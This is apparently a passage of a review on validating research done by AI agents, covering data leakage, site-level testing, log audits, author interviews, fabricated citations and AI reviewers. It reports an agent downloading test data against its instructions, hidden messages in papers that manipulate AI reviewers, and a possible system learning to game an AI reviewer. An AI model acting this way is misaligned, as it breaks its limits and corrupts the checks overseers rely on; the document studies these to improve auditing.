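The correct ρ depends on the comparison. If two models score the same images, ρ should be the correlation between the *differences* in their scores, which may be much smaller because the same patients are difficult for both models.

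Correcting for dependence requires knowing which records belong together. *Differential associations of the timing and amount of social media use*, a survey of students at ten institutions in Pakistan, did not record which institution each student attended. The researchers could only calculate that a correlation of 0.02 between students at the same institution would have made their standard errors 31% larger. An AI system likewise cannot correct for repeated records from the same patient if its dataset has no patient identifiers.

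### Correcting the error bars

The simplest correction is to calculate one average per patient and analyse the 50 averages. Cluster-robust standard errors make a similar correction in more complicated analyses. They estimate from the data how much patients differ from one another, so the analyst doesn't have to guess ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes them as a sliding scale. If a group's records are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, each record counts as a separate observation.

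Another method is the cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws 50 patients at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and takes all the images of each patient drawn. The analyst recalculates the result for each of, say, 2,000 such draws and uses the range of the middle 95% of results as the confidence interval. For a time series, a block bootstrap draws stretches of consecutive records, such as whole weeks, which preserves the dependence within each stretch.

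These methods need a fair number of groups, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50. Fifty patients are therefore probably enough, but three hospitals are too few. The paper warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also found in simulations that the standard clustered intervals can fail when there is little data.

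### Splitting by patient or by time

Wider error bars don't correct a score that is too high. A score can be too high when one patient's records are in both the training and the test data, because the model can then recognise the patient instead of the disease.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) illustrates this with a constructed example of 30 people, each with 20 short stretches of brain recording. Randomly splitting the 600 stretches into training and test sets gives an accuracy of 97.0%. Testing the model on each person in turn, after training it only on the others, gives 71.0%. Repeating the random split would still give about 97%, because stretches from the same people would again be in both the training and test sets.

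The remedy is to split the data into training and test sets by whatever will be new when people use the model. A diagnostic tool for new patients needs a split by patient, with data from both of a person's eyes in the same set. A tool that will only monitor one person can reasonably train on that person's earlier recordings.

Researchers often treat related data as independent. A widely used malaria dataset has 27,558 images of cells from about 200 slides. Every file name includes the slide's identifier, yet *MalariaNet* reports that researchers usually split the images at random by cell. In *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of AI systems that read dental X-rays, only 4 of 16 publications confirmed that they had split the data by patient.

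A leaky split can also change which method scores best. In *Refnd* (2026), a neural network clearly beat a simple linear model on biological sequences when the split was random. When closely related sequences were kept on the same side of the split, the linear model did slightly better on average. An AI system that tries many methods and keeps the one with the best score could therefore choose the one that benefits most from the leak.

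Test data can leak even when the split looks correct. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) describes a project in which a language model assessed 21 recorded consultations with 19 child patients, using labelled examples in its prompt. The code kept the recording under test out of the examples, but it did not exclude other recordings of the same patient. Two patients had a second recording, and for 3 of the 21 recordings the code picked an example from the same patient. A second model was then trained on stored predictions for other patients. Some of those predictions had been made using the test patient's labels as examples, which a check of the final split alone would have missed.

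The usual rule for forecasts is to train on earlier data and test on later data, but a model can still use future information from within a single patient's record. In *Auto-MD-bench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build models that decide every hour whether to raise an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team then cut off the end of each patient's record and reran the code. If the alarms for the remaining hours changed, the code must have used information from the future. The team found this in 3 of the 13 experiments they tested this way. The test takes little work and would suit almost any forecasting program.

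### Kapoor and Narayanan's list

These mistakes predate AI agents. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Leakage here means that the way researchers collected, sampled or processed the data created a spurious link between a model's inputs and the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan sorted it into eight types. One is dependence between training and test records. Another is sampling bias, such as testing a model in one region and making claims about others, so the list covers both meanings of non-IID.

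They also reproduced papers on predicting civil wars, in which complex models seemed far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the leaks, the complex models did not do substantively better.

The two researchers keep a running list of papers affected by leakage, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. Its latest update, from May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews. Eleven of the reviews report dependence between training and test data, and six report sampling bias. In one review of satellite imaging, all 17 papers had dependent training and test data.

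The list can't give an overall error rate because it includes only reviews that found errors. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the total is a vast underestimate. The update predates nearly all AI scientist systems, so people made these errors. But language models are trained on published papers and code, and they may well have learned to make the same errors.

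### Testing at another hospital

Splitting the data by patient doesn't show whether a model works at other hospitals, because every hospital still contributes patients to both the training and test sets. In a leave-one-site-out test, researchers train the model on all the hospitals except one, test it on that one, and repeat this for each hospital.

Results can differ a lot between tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested four agents, all running on the language model Qwen3.8 Flash, and compared how each agent's models scored at familiar and new hospitals. At the new hospitals, the models kept 99% to 100% of their score when predicting deaths in intensive care, but only 41% to 63% for sepsis alarms.

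The agents were not clearly the cause, since simple models with fixed settings kept 99% and 52%. The training data may explain more, because the intensive-care data came from 208 hospitals and the sepsis data from two hospital systems. A model trained on data from many hospitals probably has more chance to learn which patterns are local, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

A model can do well on average across sites but badly at one of them. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied predictions of death in hospital for 1.79 million admissions at 12 Chinese hospitals. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model ranked the patient who died as higher risk in 92.5% of pairs overall but only 86.6% at the worst hospital, so it was wrong nearly twice as often there. The lowest of 12 scores will be low partly by chance, so a paper should also state how many patients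 each hospital had.

The team resampled whole hospitals as well as individual patients. Resampling hospitals gave much more uncertainty about a measure of the model's clinical benefit than resampling patients did. Data from millions of admissions can give a precise estimate of the model's performance at these 12 hospitals but still leave its performance at another hospital very uncertain.

### An agent that designs federated learning

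Hospitals often can't share patient records. In federated learning, a central server sends a model to each hospital, which trains it on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model. The server combines the changes, for instance by averaging them, and sends out the updated model for another round. The hospitals' data usually differ in amount and kind, so a method that works well on pooled data may do badly in this setting.

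In *Auto-FL-Research* (July 2026), Roth, Xu and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA gave this problem to a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.5. The agent could change how each hospital trained the model, how the server combined the hospitals' updates and, within a size limit, the design of the model itself. It was not allowed to change the data, the measure of success, the number of training rounds or the way the hospitals and the server communicated. Before each run, a program checked that the communication rules had been followed, but no technical barrier stopped the agent from editing forbidden files.

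The agent tried up to 100 candidates on each of eleven tasks. A log recorded every candidate, including those that crashed. Each search took between an hour and a half and three days. Throughout the search, the agent could see the same score that the team would later report, so the winning candidate's score was likely to be too high, for the reasons given in the last section.

The team therefore reran each winner and the original method with the same five seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines, among other things, the model's random starting values and the order in which it processes the records.

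The table shows the five healthcare tasks. The data come from *FLamby* (Ogier du Terrail, Ayed and colleagues, 2022), a collection built from real medical datasets. Each task has its own measure of success, and 1 is always a perfect score.

| Task | Sites | Original method | Agent's winner | Average gain over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart Disease (diagnosis) | 4 hospitals | 0.721 | 0.794 | 0.074 ± 0.003 |
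| TCGA-BRCA (breast cancer survival) | 6 regional groups | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.001 ± 0.022 |
| IXI (outlining the brain in MRI scans) | 3 hospitals | 0.791 | 0.990 | 0.198 ± 0.0004 |
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | 6 hospitals | 0.494 | 0.640 | 0.146 ± 0.020 |
| Camelyon16 (tumours on tissue slides) | 2 hospitals | 0.586 | 0.749 | 0.163 ± 0.042 |

Gains held up on four of these five tasks and on five of the six others, which included recognising handwriting and predicting the next word in Reddit posts. Some of the large gains partly reflect a weak starting point. On ISIC2019, for example, the winner was still 0.11 below the strongest published result the team used for comparison.

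#### Two gains that disappeared

On TCGA-BRCA, the best candidate scored 0.843 during the search. The score is the share of patient pairs that the model puts in the right order of survival. Over five random seeds, that candidate averaged 0.808, practically the same as the original method, so the agent had apparently picked it because of a lucky run.

The same thing happened on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces. The winner averaged 0.924 over five seeds, and the original method averaged 0.925. The team then reran other leading candidates and found only one small gain, which could also have been due to chance. The original method already scored 92.5%, so there may have been little room for improvement.

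#### A gain that only seemed to hold

The Heart Disease result looked like one of the safest, with a gain more than 20 times its margin of error. The agent also found the same mechanism in two of three separate searches.

As a stricter check, the team then divided each hospital's evaluation patients into two parts, chose the best-performing method on one part, and compared it with the original method on the other. The gain disappeared, but the same procedure left a gain of 0.030 on the handwriting task.

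Repeating the run with five seeds could not have caught this, because every run used the same test patients. A method that happens to suit those patients will suit them again with a new seed. The agreement between the three searches is also weak evidence, because all three optimized a score on those same patients.

The held-out check is not conclusive either. The dataset has only 740 records. Assuming a third of them were used for evaluation, each half of the evaluation set would have about 120 patients, and the standard error of an accuracy near 75% would be about 4 points. A real gain of 7 points could be hard to detect with so few patients. The best program was also selected again for this check, and it may not have been the one in the table. So the Heart Disease gain is unproven, but it has not been shown to be false.

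#### A real gain with the wrong explanation

On Camelyon16, the agent consulted the research literature and then tried a model based on DSMIL, a published design for analysing tissue slides. The best score rose from 0.548 to 0.778, an increase that anyone reading the log would naturally attribute to the new design.

The team tested that explanation by running a control search without the literature and with the original model design. One candidate from that search averaged 0.794 over five seeds, compared with 0.749 for the DSMIL-based winner. Better training settings were evidently enough to produce the gain, so the evidence doesn't support DSMIL as its cause. The control search's top candidate also had a lucky run, scoring 0.834 on one seed but averaging only 0.738 over five.

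A similar control changed the interpretation of the agent's gain on Sent140, a task of judging the sentiment of short texts, because an ordinary scripted search through standard settings produced the same gain. A paper that claims to explain why a method works needs a run that removes the supposed cause and keeps everything else the same, including the number of attempts.

### What five seeds establish

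Rerunning a winner with five seeds shows whether its gain depends on a lucky seed. This is well worth doing, because it took little extra work and exposed two of eleven results as false. Roth and colleagues say that their intervals should not count as formal hypothesis tests.

But the seeds vary only the randomness in training, while the patients and hospitals stay the same. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured several sources of variation on five machine-learning tasks and found that the choice of data caused the most variance. A model's random starting values generally caused less than half as much. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own seed runs, whose scores differed by less than half a point. Those runs show that a score is reproducible but can't show whether one model is better than another.

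The IXI result is the clearest example. Its margin of ±0.0004 means that another run on the same three hospitals would almost certainly give the same gain, but we can't infer from it whether the gain would hold at a fourth. As Baygin and colleagues put it, ten thousand images from three centres still provide only three tests of whether a model works at a new centre.

Results from three hospitals can't establish much. A new method that was no better than the old one would have an even chance of winning at each hospital, and a 1 in 8 chance of winning at all three. It takes five wins out of five to bring that chance below 5%, and only TCGA-BRCA and ISIC2019 have that many sites. A test that also uses the size of the gains can find evidence of an improvement with fewer hospitals if the gains are very similar, but it still has to assume that the hospitals are typical of others.

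### Supporting a claim about new sites

To claim that a method works at new hospitals, researchers have to keep some hospitals out of the search as well as the training. If a team lets an agent choose a method using data from all four heart-disease hospitals and then runs a leave-one-site-out test on the winner, the hospital left out has already influenced the choice. A fair test repeats the whole search for each hospital, with that hospital's data excluded. For Heart Disease, where one search took 1.9 hours, four searches would take under eight hours. For IXI, three searches would take about nine days, still far less time than most clinical studies take.

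The stronger test uses hospitals that contributed nothing to the original dataset. Before seeing any results from these hospitals, the team should stop changing the winning method and choose the measure of success and the smallest useful gain. It should then run the old and new methods at each hospital and publish every result. Five hospitals with different scanners and patients would be more convincing than five branches of one chain. Data from a later year would test whether the gain lasts.

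If a method does badly at a new hospital, some local data may help. In Zhou and colleagues' sepsis task, Codex's models kept 52% of their score at the new hospital, and 67% when the agent also had 500 labelled patients from there. A claim based on the better result must then say that a hospital has to label 500 of its own patients first.

Some projects don't need to make claims about new sites. Hospitals that train a model together may only want it to work for their own future patients. The right test for them uses new patients from the same hospitals. Leaving one hospital out of training and testing the model there would measure how well it works at a new hospital, which they don't need to know.

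## What do reviewers need besides the paper?

A paper may claim that a method works at a new hospital without mentioning that the AI agent saw that hospital's data during its search, or that it tried a hundred other methods first. Reviewers can't find this out from the paper alone, but they might if they also had the code and the log trace, which is the full record of what the agent tried, ran and discarded.

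### Four faults, with and without the log

Luo and colleagues measured how much difference the code and log make to detecting faults. They gave an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, research projects produced by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and asked whether each project had a particular fault. They tested the four faults they had set traps for earlier, including leaked test data and post-hoc selection. For each fault, the auditor judged 200 projects, half of which had it. Where the two systems rarely or never produced a fault, the team inserted it by hand and, for leakage, edited the logs to match.

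In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the paper alone and the second is for the paper with logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable datasets | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
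| Overall | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47.0% → 78.3% | 44.3% → 30.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Leakage became the easiest fault to judge once the auditor had the code, which shows directly what data the training step uses. Post-hoc selection remained the hardest to catch, because the auditor has to compare the reported run with all the others in the log.

Half the projects in this test were faulty, probably a far higher share than a journal would see. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions have a certain fault. At its overall rates, the auditor would flag 78 of them and 270 of the 900 sound papers. An editor who rejected all 348 flagged papers would be right about only 22% of them.

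The flags are still useful. Of the 652 papers that the auditor doesn't flag, only 22 (about 3%) are faulty. An auditor with only the paper would flag 446 papers, of which 47 (10.5%) are faulty, almost the same rate as if the papers were picked at random.

Checking for all four faults makes false alarms more common. If the four checks err independently, a paper with none of the faults has a 77% chance of getting at least one flag. A person therefore has to follow up each flag, which is much quicker if the auditor quotes the line of code or log that prompted it.

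Some of the false alarms may point to real problems of another kind. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI auditor flagged scientific code that had passed numeric tests written by scientists. Of the 20 flags the team read, some identified real differences between the code and its description, while others came from contradictory instructions or from tests too weak to distinguish correct code from incorrect code. The team did not establish how many of the flags pointed to actual defects.

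### A record that an auditor can search

A log can run to millions of lines, so reviewers also need to be able to find things in it. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) compared the records of three systems that had each built a classifier of variable stars: their own AI scientist system, also called DiscoveryAgent; Kosmos, a rival system; and an ordinary coding agent run in a loop.

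The team took 50 claims from each system's final report and corrupted 25 of them to make the results look better, by raising a number, deleting a caveat or inventing a validation step. They did this five times for each system, with a different selection of claims each time. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

With DiscoveryAgent's records, the auditor achieved an F1 score of 0.965, where 1 means it caught every corrupted claim and raised no false alarms. It scored lower with the other two systems' records, and the gap was wider with weaker auditors. Without records, it scored 0.268 on DiscoveryAgent's report, 0.135 on Kosmos's and 0.315 on the coding agent's. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.667, so the auditor must have missed most of the corrupted claims.

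The three systems kept very different records. DiscoveryAgent saves its complete state and a readable summary after every step, and labels each version of the code with the step that produced it. Kosmos supplied 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and output files, and the coding agent left one large working folder.

Auditors can miss errors when the evidence is available but hard to find. One corrupted claim in the Kosmos report gave the share of stars with data in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the obvious summary file only pointed to another file with the true figure. In the coding agent's report, the team deleted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion. The evidence was in the folder but scattered across separate experiments.

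Queen and colleagues built DiscoveryAgent and designed its records for this kind of audit, so an outside team should repeat the comparison. The corruptions may also have been easier to spot in some reports than in others, although DiscoveryAgent kept its lead when the team adjusted for language models' ratings of difficulty.

The test also covers only whether a report matches its record. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as related. This grouping makes no biological sense, but a report could describe it accurately and pass this kind of audit. Someone who knows the biology would still have to notice the mistake.

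#### Human reviewers with an AI auditor

Queen and colleagues also asked eight machine-learning researchers to spend up to an hour looking for errors in an AI-written paper that contained 36 inserted ones. Four had the paper and the code but were not allowed to use AI. The other four also had DiscoveryAgent's records and an AI auditor they could question about those records. The first group found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each, and the second found 3.5.

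That is a big difference for such a small study, but the second group had both the records and an AI assistant, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Even with this help, the reviewers missed about nine in ten errors. They also had to check the auditor's work. One reviewer pointed to evidence in a figure that contradicted one of the auditor's objections, and the auditor withdrew that objection.

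The records were also useful outside the experiment. An audit revealed that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data for a protein mutation task, against its instructions. Because the records showed when this had happened, the team could go back to the last clean version, block the source and rerun only the later rounds.

#### Linking each claim to its evidence

*AutoResearch AI* (2026) argues that collecting prompts, tool calls and outputs isn't enough to make research auditable. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes recording what evidence supports each claim, which earlier files that evidence came from, and who or what accepted it. As a simple version of this, a journal could ask for a table listing the script, run and output file behind every main result.

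A claim can be linked to evidence and still not match it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, built a system called Xcientist that ties claims to sources, code and experiments. In their own audit, 3.6% to 16.7% of its accepted claims didn't match the evidence, depending on the task and type of evidence. Three other systems did worse in every comparison.

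### Asking the authors about their own paper

An editor can also learn a lot by talking to the authors. Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) and a co-author of the detection study by Luo and colleagues, tried this between 14 and 28 August 2026. Shah informally picked ten submissions that were heading for desk rejection (rejection by an editor without peer review) and invited their authors to discuss them.

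机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) summarises the account Shah published on the journal's blog on 16 September. One paper's author withdrew it, another was too busy to talk, and a third made an appointment but didn't turn up. Shah met the other seven papers' authors, who included students, university teachers and independent researchers.

Three papers each had a single author, who couldn't answer basic questions about the problem, the notation or the claimed results. Two of these authors seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the third couldn't find where the paper supported several results in its abstract. In three more cases, the authors could explain the general idea but struggled with the technical details. Only one paper's author answered everything, and Shah found a major error in one of that paper's main conclusions, which the author acknowledged. TMLR rejected all ten papers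 and allowed only this author to resubmit.

After the meetings, two of the authors who had failed the basic questions sent written answers. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, rated both as 100% AI. Another author, while explaining the analysis, unwittingly described p-hacking (changing the analysis until the result becomes significant) from start to finish. A reviewer with only the paper might never have discovered the p-hacking.

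The sample was small and came entirely from papers that an editor already considered poor, so it can't show how many of TMLR's authors don't understand their own papers. An author's understanding also doesn't settle whether a paper is right, as the one fully explained paper shows. Interviews are better for finding out whether anyone can take responsibility for the work and answer a reviewer's questions about it.

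They are also slow. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, roughly three hours each, even with a language model helping to read them. By contrast, *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* (Reiter, 2026) describes rejecting a paper if an editor still can't understand it after 10 to 15 minutes.

Shah and three colleagues have since proposed an automated exam, greCAPTCHA. It generates questions from the paper and from a statement of what the author contributed, and the author answers them under supervision. In a test with 31 researchers, the scores distinguished their own papers from unfamiliar ones fairly well. One participant had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper.

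But even at best, the exam failed about one in five genuine authors. Some participants objected that they were asked about parts their co-authors had done, and others worried that the exam would disadvantage slow typists and non-native English speakers. With an error rate this high, a journal could reasonably talk to an author because of a low score, but not reject the paper because of it.

### References that don't exist

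Reviewers don't need logs to find an invented reference, because they can look it up. Few do this for every reference, and the fakes can be convincing. According to a Lancet letter excerpted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, they are often correctly formatted, with the names of real researchers and plausible dates.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published that letter in May 2026. They used software to check about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose about tenfold:

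| Period | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The papers had 125.6 million references between them. According to Practical Neurology, the software searched four databases for the 97.1 million that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research. It counted a reference as invented if none of the databases had it. If the publication was real but the identifier was wrong, it recorded an ordinary error. The software skipped the remaining 23% because they had no PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, which suggests that the skipped references contain many more fakes.

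False alarms were the team's main technical problem. If the software had wrongly flagged one reference in 10,000, it would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, whereas the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the authors works, reports nearly 3,000 papers with invented references. The team therefore had people check a language model's initial screening. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the final accuracy was 91%.

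Topaz also says there that the study doesn't prove what caused the increase. The rate began to climb steeply in mid-2024, about when one would expect papers written with chatbots to reach print, but companies that sell ready-made papers may also have contributed. Topaz became interested in the subject after a chatbot put an invented reference in a commentary Topaz was writing. Topaz had checked the references and missed it, but the journal's editor noticed.

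When the team checked, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Topaz wants journals to check references automatically before peer review, and says the technology is ready but publishers would have to pay for it and change how they work. This seems to be the easiest reform in the area, since the check takes no expertise and reveals nothing confidential. But it can't show that a real reference supports the sentence that cites it, or detect an invented dataset.

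### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can check references and compare the numbers in a paper's abstract with those in its tables. How much else it can catch depends on what the paper contains. A mathematical paper includes the whole proof, which helps explain why OSVerify could find real mistakes in OpenAI's preprints. An empirical paper leaves out much of the relevant evidence, which is one reason the AI reviewer in Miao and colleagues' study passed most of the analyses by opinionated agents.

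AI reviewers are also easy to mislead. Luo and colleagues cite reports of researchers hiding messages to AI reviewers in their papers, and an experiment in which such messages were quite successful at getting favourable reviews. A journal can look for hidden messages by comparing the text a computer extracts from a paper with the visible page. But other studies they cite manipulated AI reviewers by rewording the abstract or main text, which is much harder to detect. If developers reward an AI scientist system for good scores from an AI reviewer, the system could learn to write this way without anyone intending it. Luo and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

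In July 2026 TMLR began an experiment that adds one AI review to the usual human reviews of every submission. The AI review covers only soundness (whether the evidence supports the claims). It doesn't recommend acceptance or rejection, and a human editor still makes that decision. This limits the damage a bad AI review can do, but if the AI reviewer sees only the paper, it will miss the same faults that Luo and colleagues' auditor missed.

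Reviewers also use AI on their own initiative. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that a detector classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR as fully AI-generated. If such reviews were distributed at random, about 61% of papers with four reviews would have at least one. When four reviewers agree, an editor may therefore have fewer than four independent opinions.

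NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, ran the AI-text detector Pangram on the 971 papers submitted to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 of them without review and ask for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. But 机器之心 reports that changing the length of text the detector examined at a time reduced the share of papers scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%. Even a perfect detector would only show who wrote the text, not who did the research or whether it was sound.

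### What the rules require

The rules that conferences and journals introduced for 2026 are mostly about how authors write papers rather than how they do the research.

| Venue | What authors have to do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Disclose any use of language models and take responsibility for the output | Desk rejection for extensive undisclosed use or invented references |
| NeurIPS position papers | Write the paper substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes | Desk rejection, or a request for evidence of human work |
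| arXiv, computer science section | Check everything that a model has produced | One-year ban for all the authors if there is clear proof that they didn't |
| TMLR | Write clearly and keep to a yearly quota of papers | Rejection |

Luo and colleagues observe that journals and conferences mostly evaluate the final paper and only occasionally the code. They recommend requiring both the code and the complete log for any research an AI system carried out autonomously.

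Disclosure takes less effort, but it depends on authors' honesty and editors' willingness to act. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, describes three requests within two months to review papers that appeared largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required a disclosure, but each was missing or incomplete, and the editors declined to act. Munger identified the AI writing by eye, so some of these judgements could be wrong.

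A useful AI disclosure is specific. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that mathematics journals and conferences should require detailed disclosures, and opens with one that names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists what it did, including finding legal precedents and helping with the bibliography. A referee with that list can check the precedents first, but can't tell from "we used AI tools" which parts to check.

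#### Cost, confidentiality and volume

The main objection to requiring logs is the work involved. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions and made decisions on 13,763 of them. Its 18,054 reviewers wrote about four reviews each. If one in ten of the 13,763 papers had a certain fault, an auditor with Luo and colleagues' error rates would flag about 4,800 papers, and someone would have to follow up each flag. Interviewing every submission's authors, at Shah's pace, would take 50,000 to 60,000 hours. Better auditors will reduce false alarms, but for now it makes sense to limit log audits to research that AI systems carried out and to papers that reviewers would otherwise accept.

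TMLR has tried to reduce the number of submissions instead. Submissions tripled in a year, and single-author submissions rose thirteenfold. Since July 2026, someone who submits only single-author papers can submit at most two a year. The limit rises with the number of co-authors, but slowly enough that adding names to a paper isn't an easy way around it.

Queen and colleagues acknowledge that DiscoveryAgent may be too expensive for some scientists, and a rule that only well-funded laboratories could meet would be unfair. Saving the log of a run costs far less than running a system like DiscoveryAgent, so a journal could reasonably require the log from everyone and pay for the audit itself.

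Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle in some fields. A hospital's logs may contain patient records, and a company's may reveal its methods or its next project. NeurIPS made Pangram agree to keep no data from the papers it scanned, and a journal could ask the same of an auditing service. Running the auditor in a read-only environment without network access, as Queen and colleagues did, would also help. If a hospital can't accept even that, it could run the audit on its own computers and send the journal only the flags, but the journal would then have to trust the hospital to report all of them.

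Authors can also edit a log before they submit it. Luo and colleagues altered logs to match the leaks they had inserted, and an author could as easily delete 99 failed runs. A log is more trustworthy if the computing platform writes it during the research and stores it where neither the author nor the AI system can change it.

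## How can the checks be combined, and what must a person decide?

A complete log records what an AI system did, but someone still has to decide whether the result is the one the paper claims. In November 2026, Eigner and colleagues proposed a procedure for this that combines software checks, an audit and a few human decisions. They intend it for any field with reliable software that an AI agent can run, but have so far tried it only on mathematics.

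### From claim to verdict

The AI system first freezes the list of claims, so that nobody can later replace one with an easier version. It then writes new code for each claim in every tool. It may not translate code it wrote for another tool, because any misreading of the claim would be copied too. After the tools have run, the system turns each piece of code back into a plain sentence, as literally as possible. If that sentence is "the code checks the identity for a = 2, b = 3 only", a reader can see that the code hasn't proved a general theorem.

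An auditor, which may be another AI system, then works through nine steps:

1. Take the frozen claims.
2. Extract the claims from the paper again.
3. Work out which artefact checks each claim, and how.
4. Run mechanical checks for known traps, such as `sorry` in a Lean proof or excluded records in a statistical script.
5. Turn each artefact back into a plain sentence.
6. Change one assumption, constant or data item at a time and rerun the check.
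7. Compare the results of step 3 with the system's own account of what it checked.
8. Log every mismatch and its severity.
9. Propose a verdict on each claim.

The auditor sees only the frozen claims, the paper and the final artefacts, since the builder's explanations could lead it to repeat the builder's mistakes. In the made-up blood-pressure trial from the first section, step 3 should reveal that the only support for a claim about 400 patients is a script that covers 310. If the auditor missed that, step 6 could still catch it, because changing the records of the other 90 patients would leave the p-value exactly the same, which means the script can't have used them.

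There are five possible verdicts. The table lists them from best to worst, with examples from earlier sections.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The auditor found no difference from the claim | The two-line Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's | ChatGPT-6's silent repair of a wrong factorisation |
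| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | A correct formal statement whose proof still contains `sorry` |
| Undecided | Nobody can yet tell whether the artefact matches the claim | A privacy proof that doesn't define neighbouring datasets |
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something else | The script that drops 90 patients |

A claim gets the worst verdict that applies to it. A changed statement counts as worse than a failed proof because readers would mistake it for an answer to the author's question.

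A person makes decisions at four points:

- Before the run, they state the claims, what would count as success, and any reading of the wording that the system must use.
- After the tools have run, they review how the system read ambiguous claims. If it misread one, they restate the claim and start a new run, and the old run stays on record.
- After the audit, they decide what to do about each mismatch. They can ask for another attempt, accept the mismatch with a label, openly amend the claim, or stop and list the gaps.
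- At the end, they accept or reject the verdicts and decide what to change in the paper.

The system can work unattended between these points because it settles ambiguous wording by published default rules. These defaults deserve a close look because, in the version for statistics, the system corrects for multiple tests only if the analysis plan says to. If someone ran a hundred analyses and the plan mentioned only the best one, that analysis could therefore pass every check.

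### A claim with two meanings

Eigner and colleagues tried the first part of the procedure on two short claims, using Claude Opus 5.5:

1. For every natural number n, 6 divides n³ − n.
2. The largest value of x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37.

The first claim is true because n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). One of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, and at least one is even.

The second can be checked using the fact that e^t ≥ t + 1 for every t. Setting t = x − 1 gives e^(x−1) ≥ x, so x·e^(−x) is at most 1/e, with equality at x = 1. Since 1/e is 0.36788…, the claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is a rounded figure. The system identified this ambiguity before running any tool and split the claim in two.

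It then ran all three claims through Wolfram Language, which manipulates formulas symbolically, MATLAB, which combines symbolic and numerical calculation, and Lean.

| Claim | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 divides n³ − n | Proved | Proved, with one step outside the tool | Proved |
| The maximum is exactly 0.37 | Refuted | Inconclusive | Refuted |
| The maximum rounds to 0.37 | Proved | Inconclusive | Proved |

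MATLAB found the value at x = 1 but couldn't show that it is the maximum. For the first claim, its code checked the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6, but only a comment explained why six cases are enough. The plain-sentence version made this easy to see.

The author now has to say which reading was meant. If it was the exact one, the paper should print 1/e instead of 0.37.

This run shows how the procedure works, but it doesn't measure how many errors the procedure catches or how much human time the procedure takes or saves. The AI system had proposed both claims, and the team stopped before the nine-step audit. They suggest testing the procedure next on claims whose correct verdicts are already known.

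### Why agreement can mislead

If the system had assumed that 0.37 was rounded, Wolfram Language, Lean and any other capable tool would have confirmed the claim. But if the author had meant the exact value, all of those proofs would have been of a different claim. Eigner and colleagues therefore never count agreement between tools or between AI systems as evidence that an artefact matches its claim.

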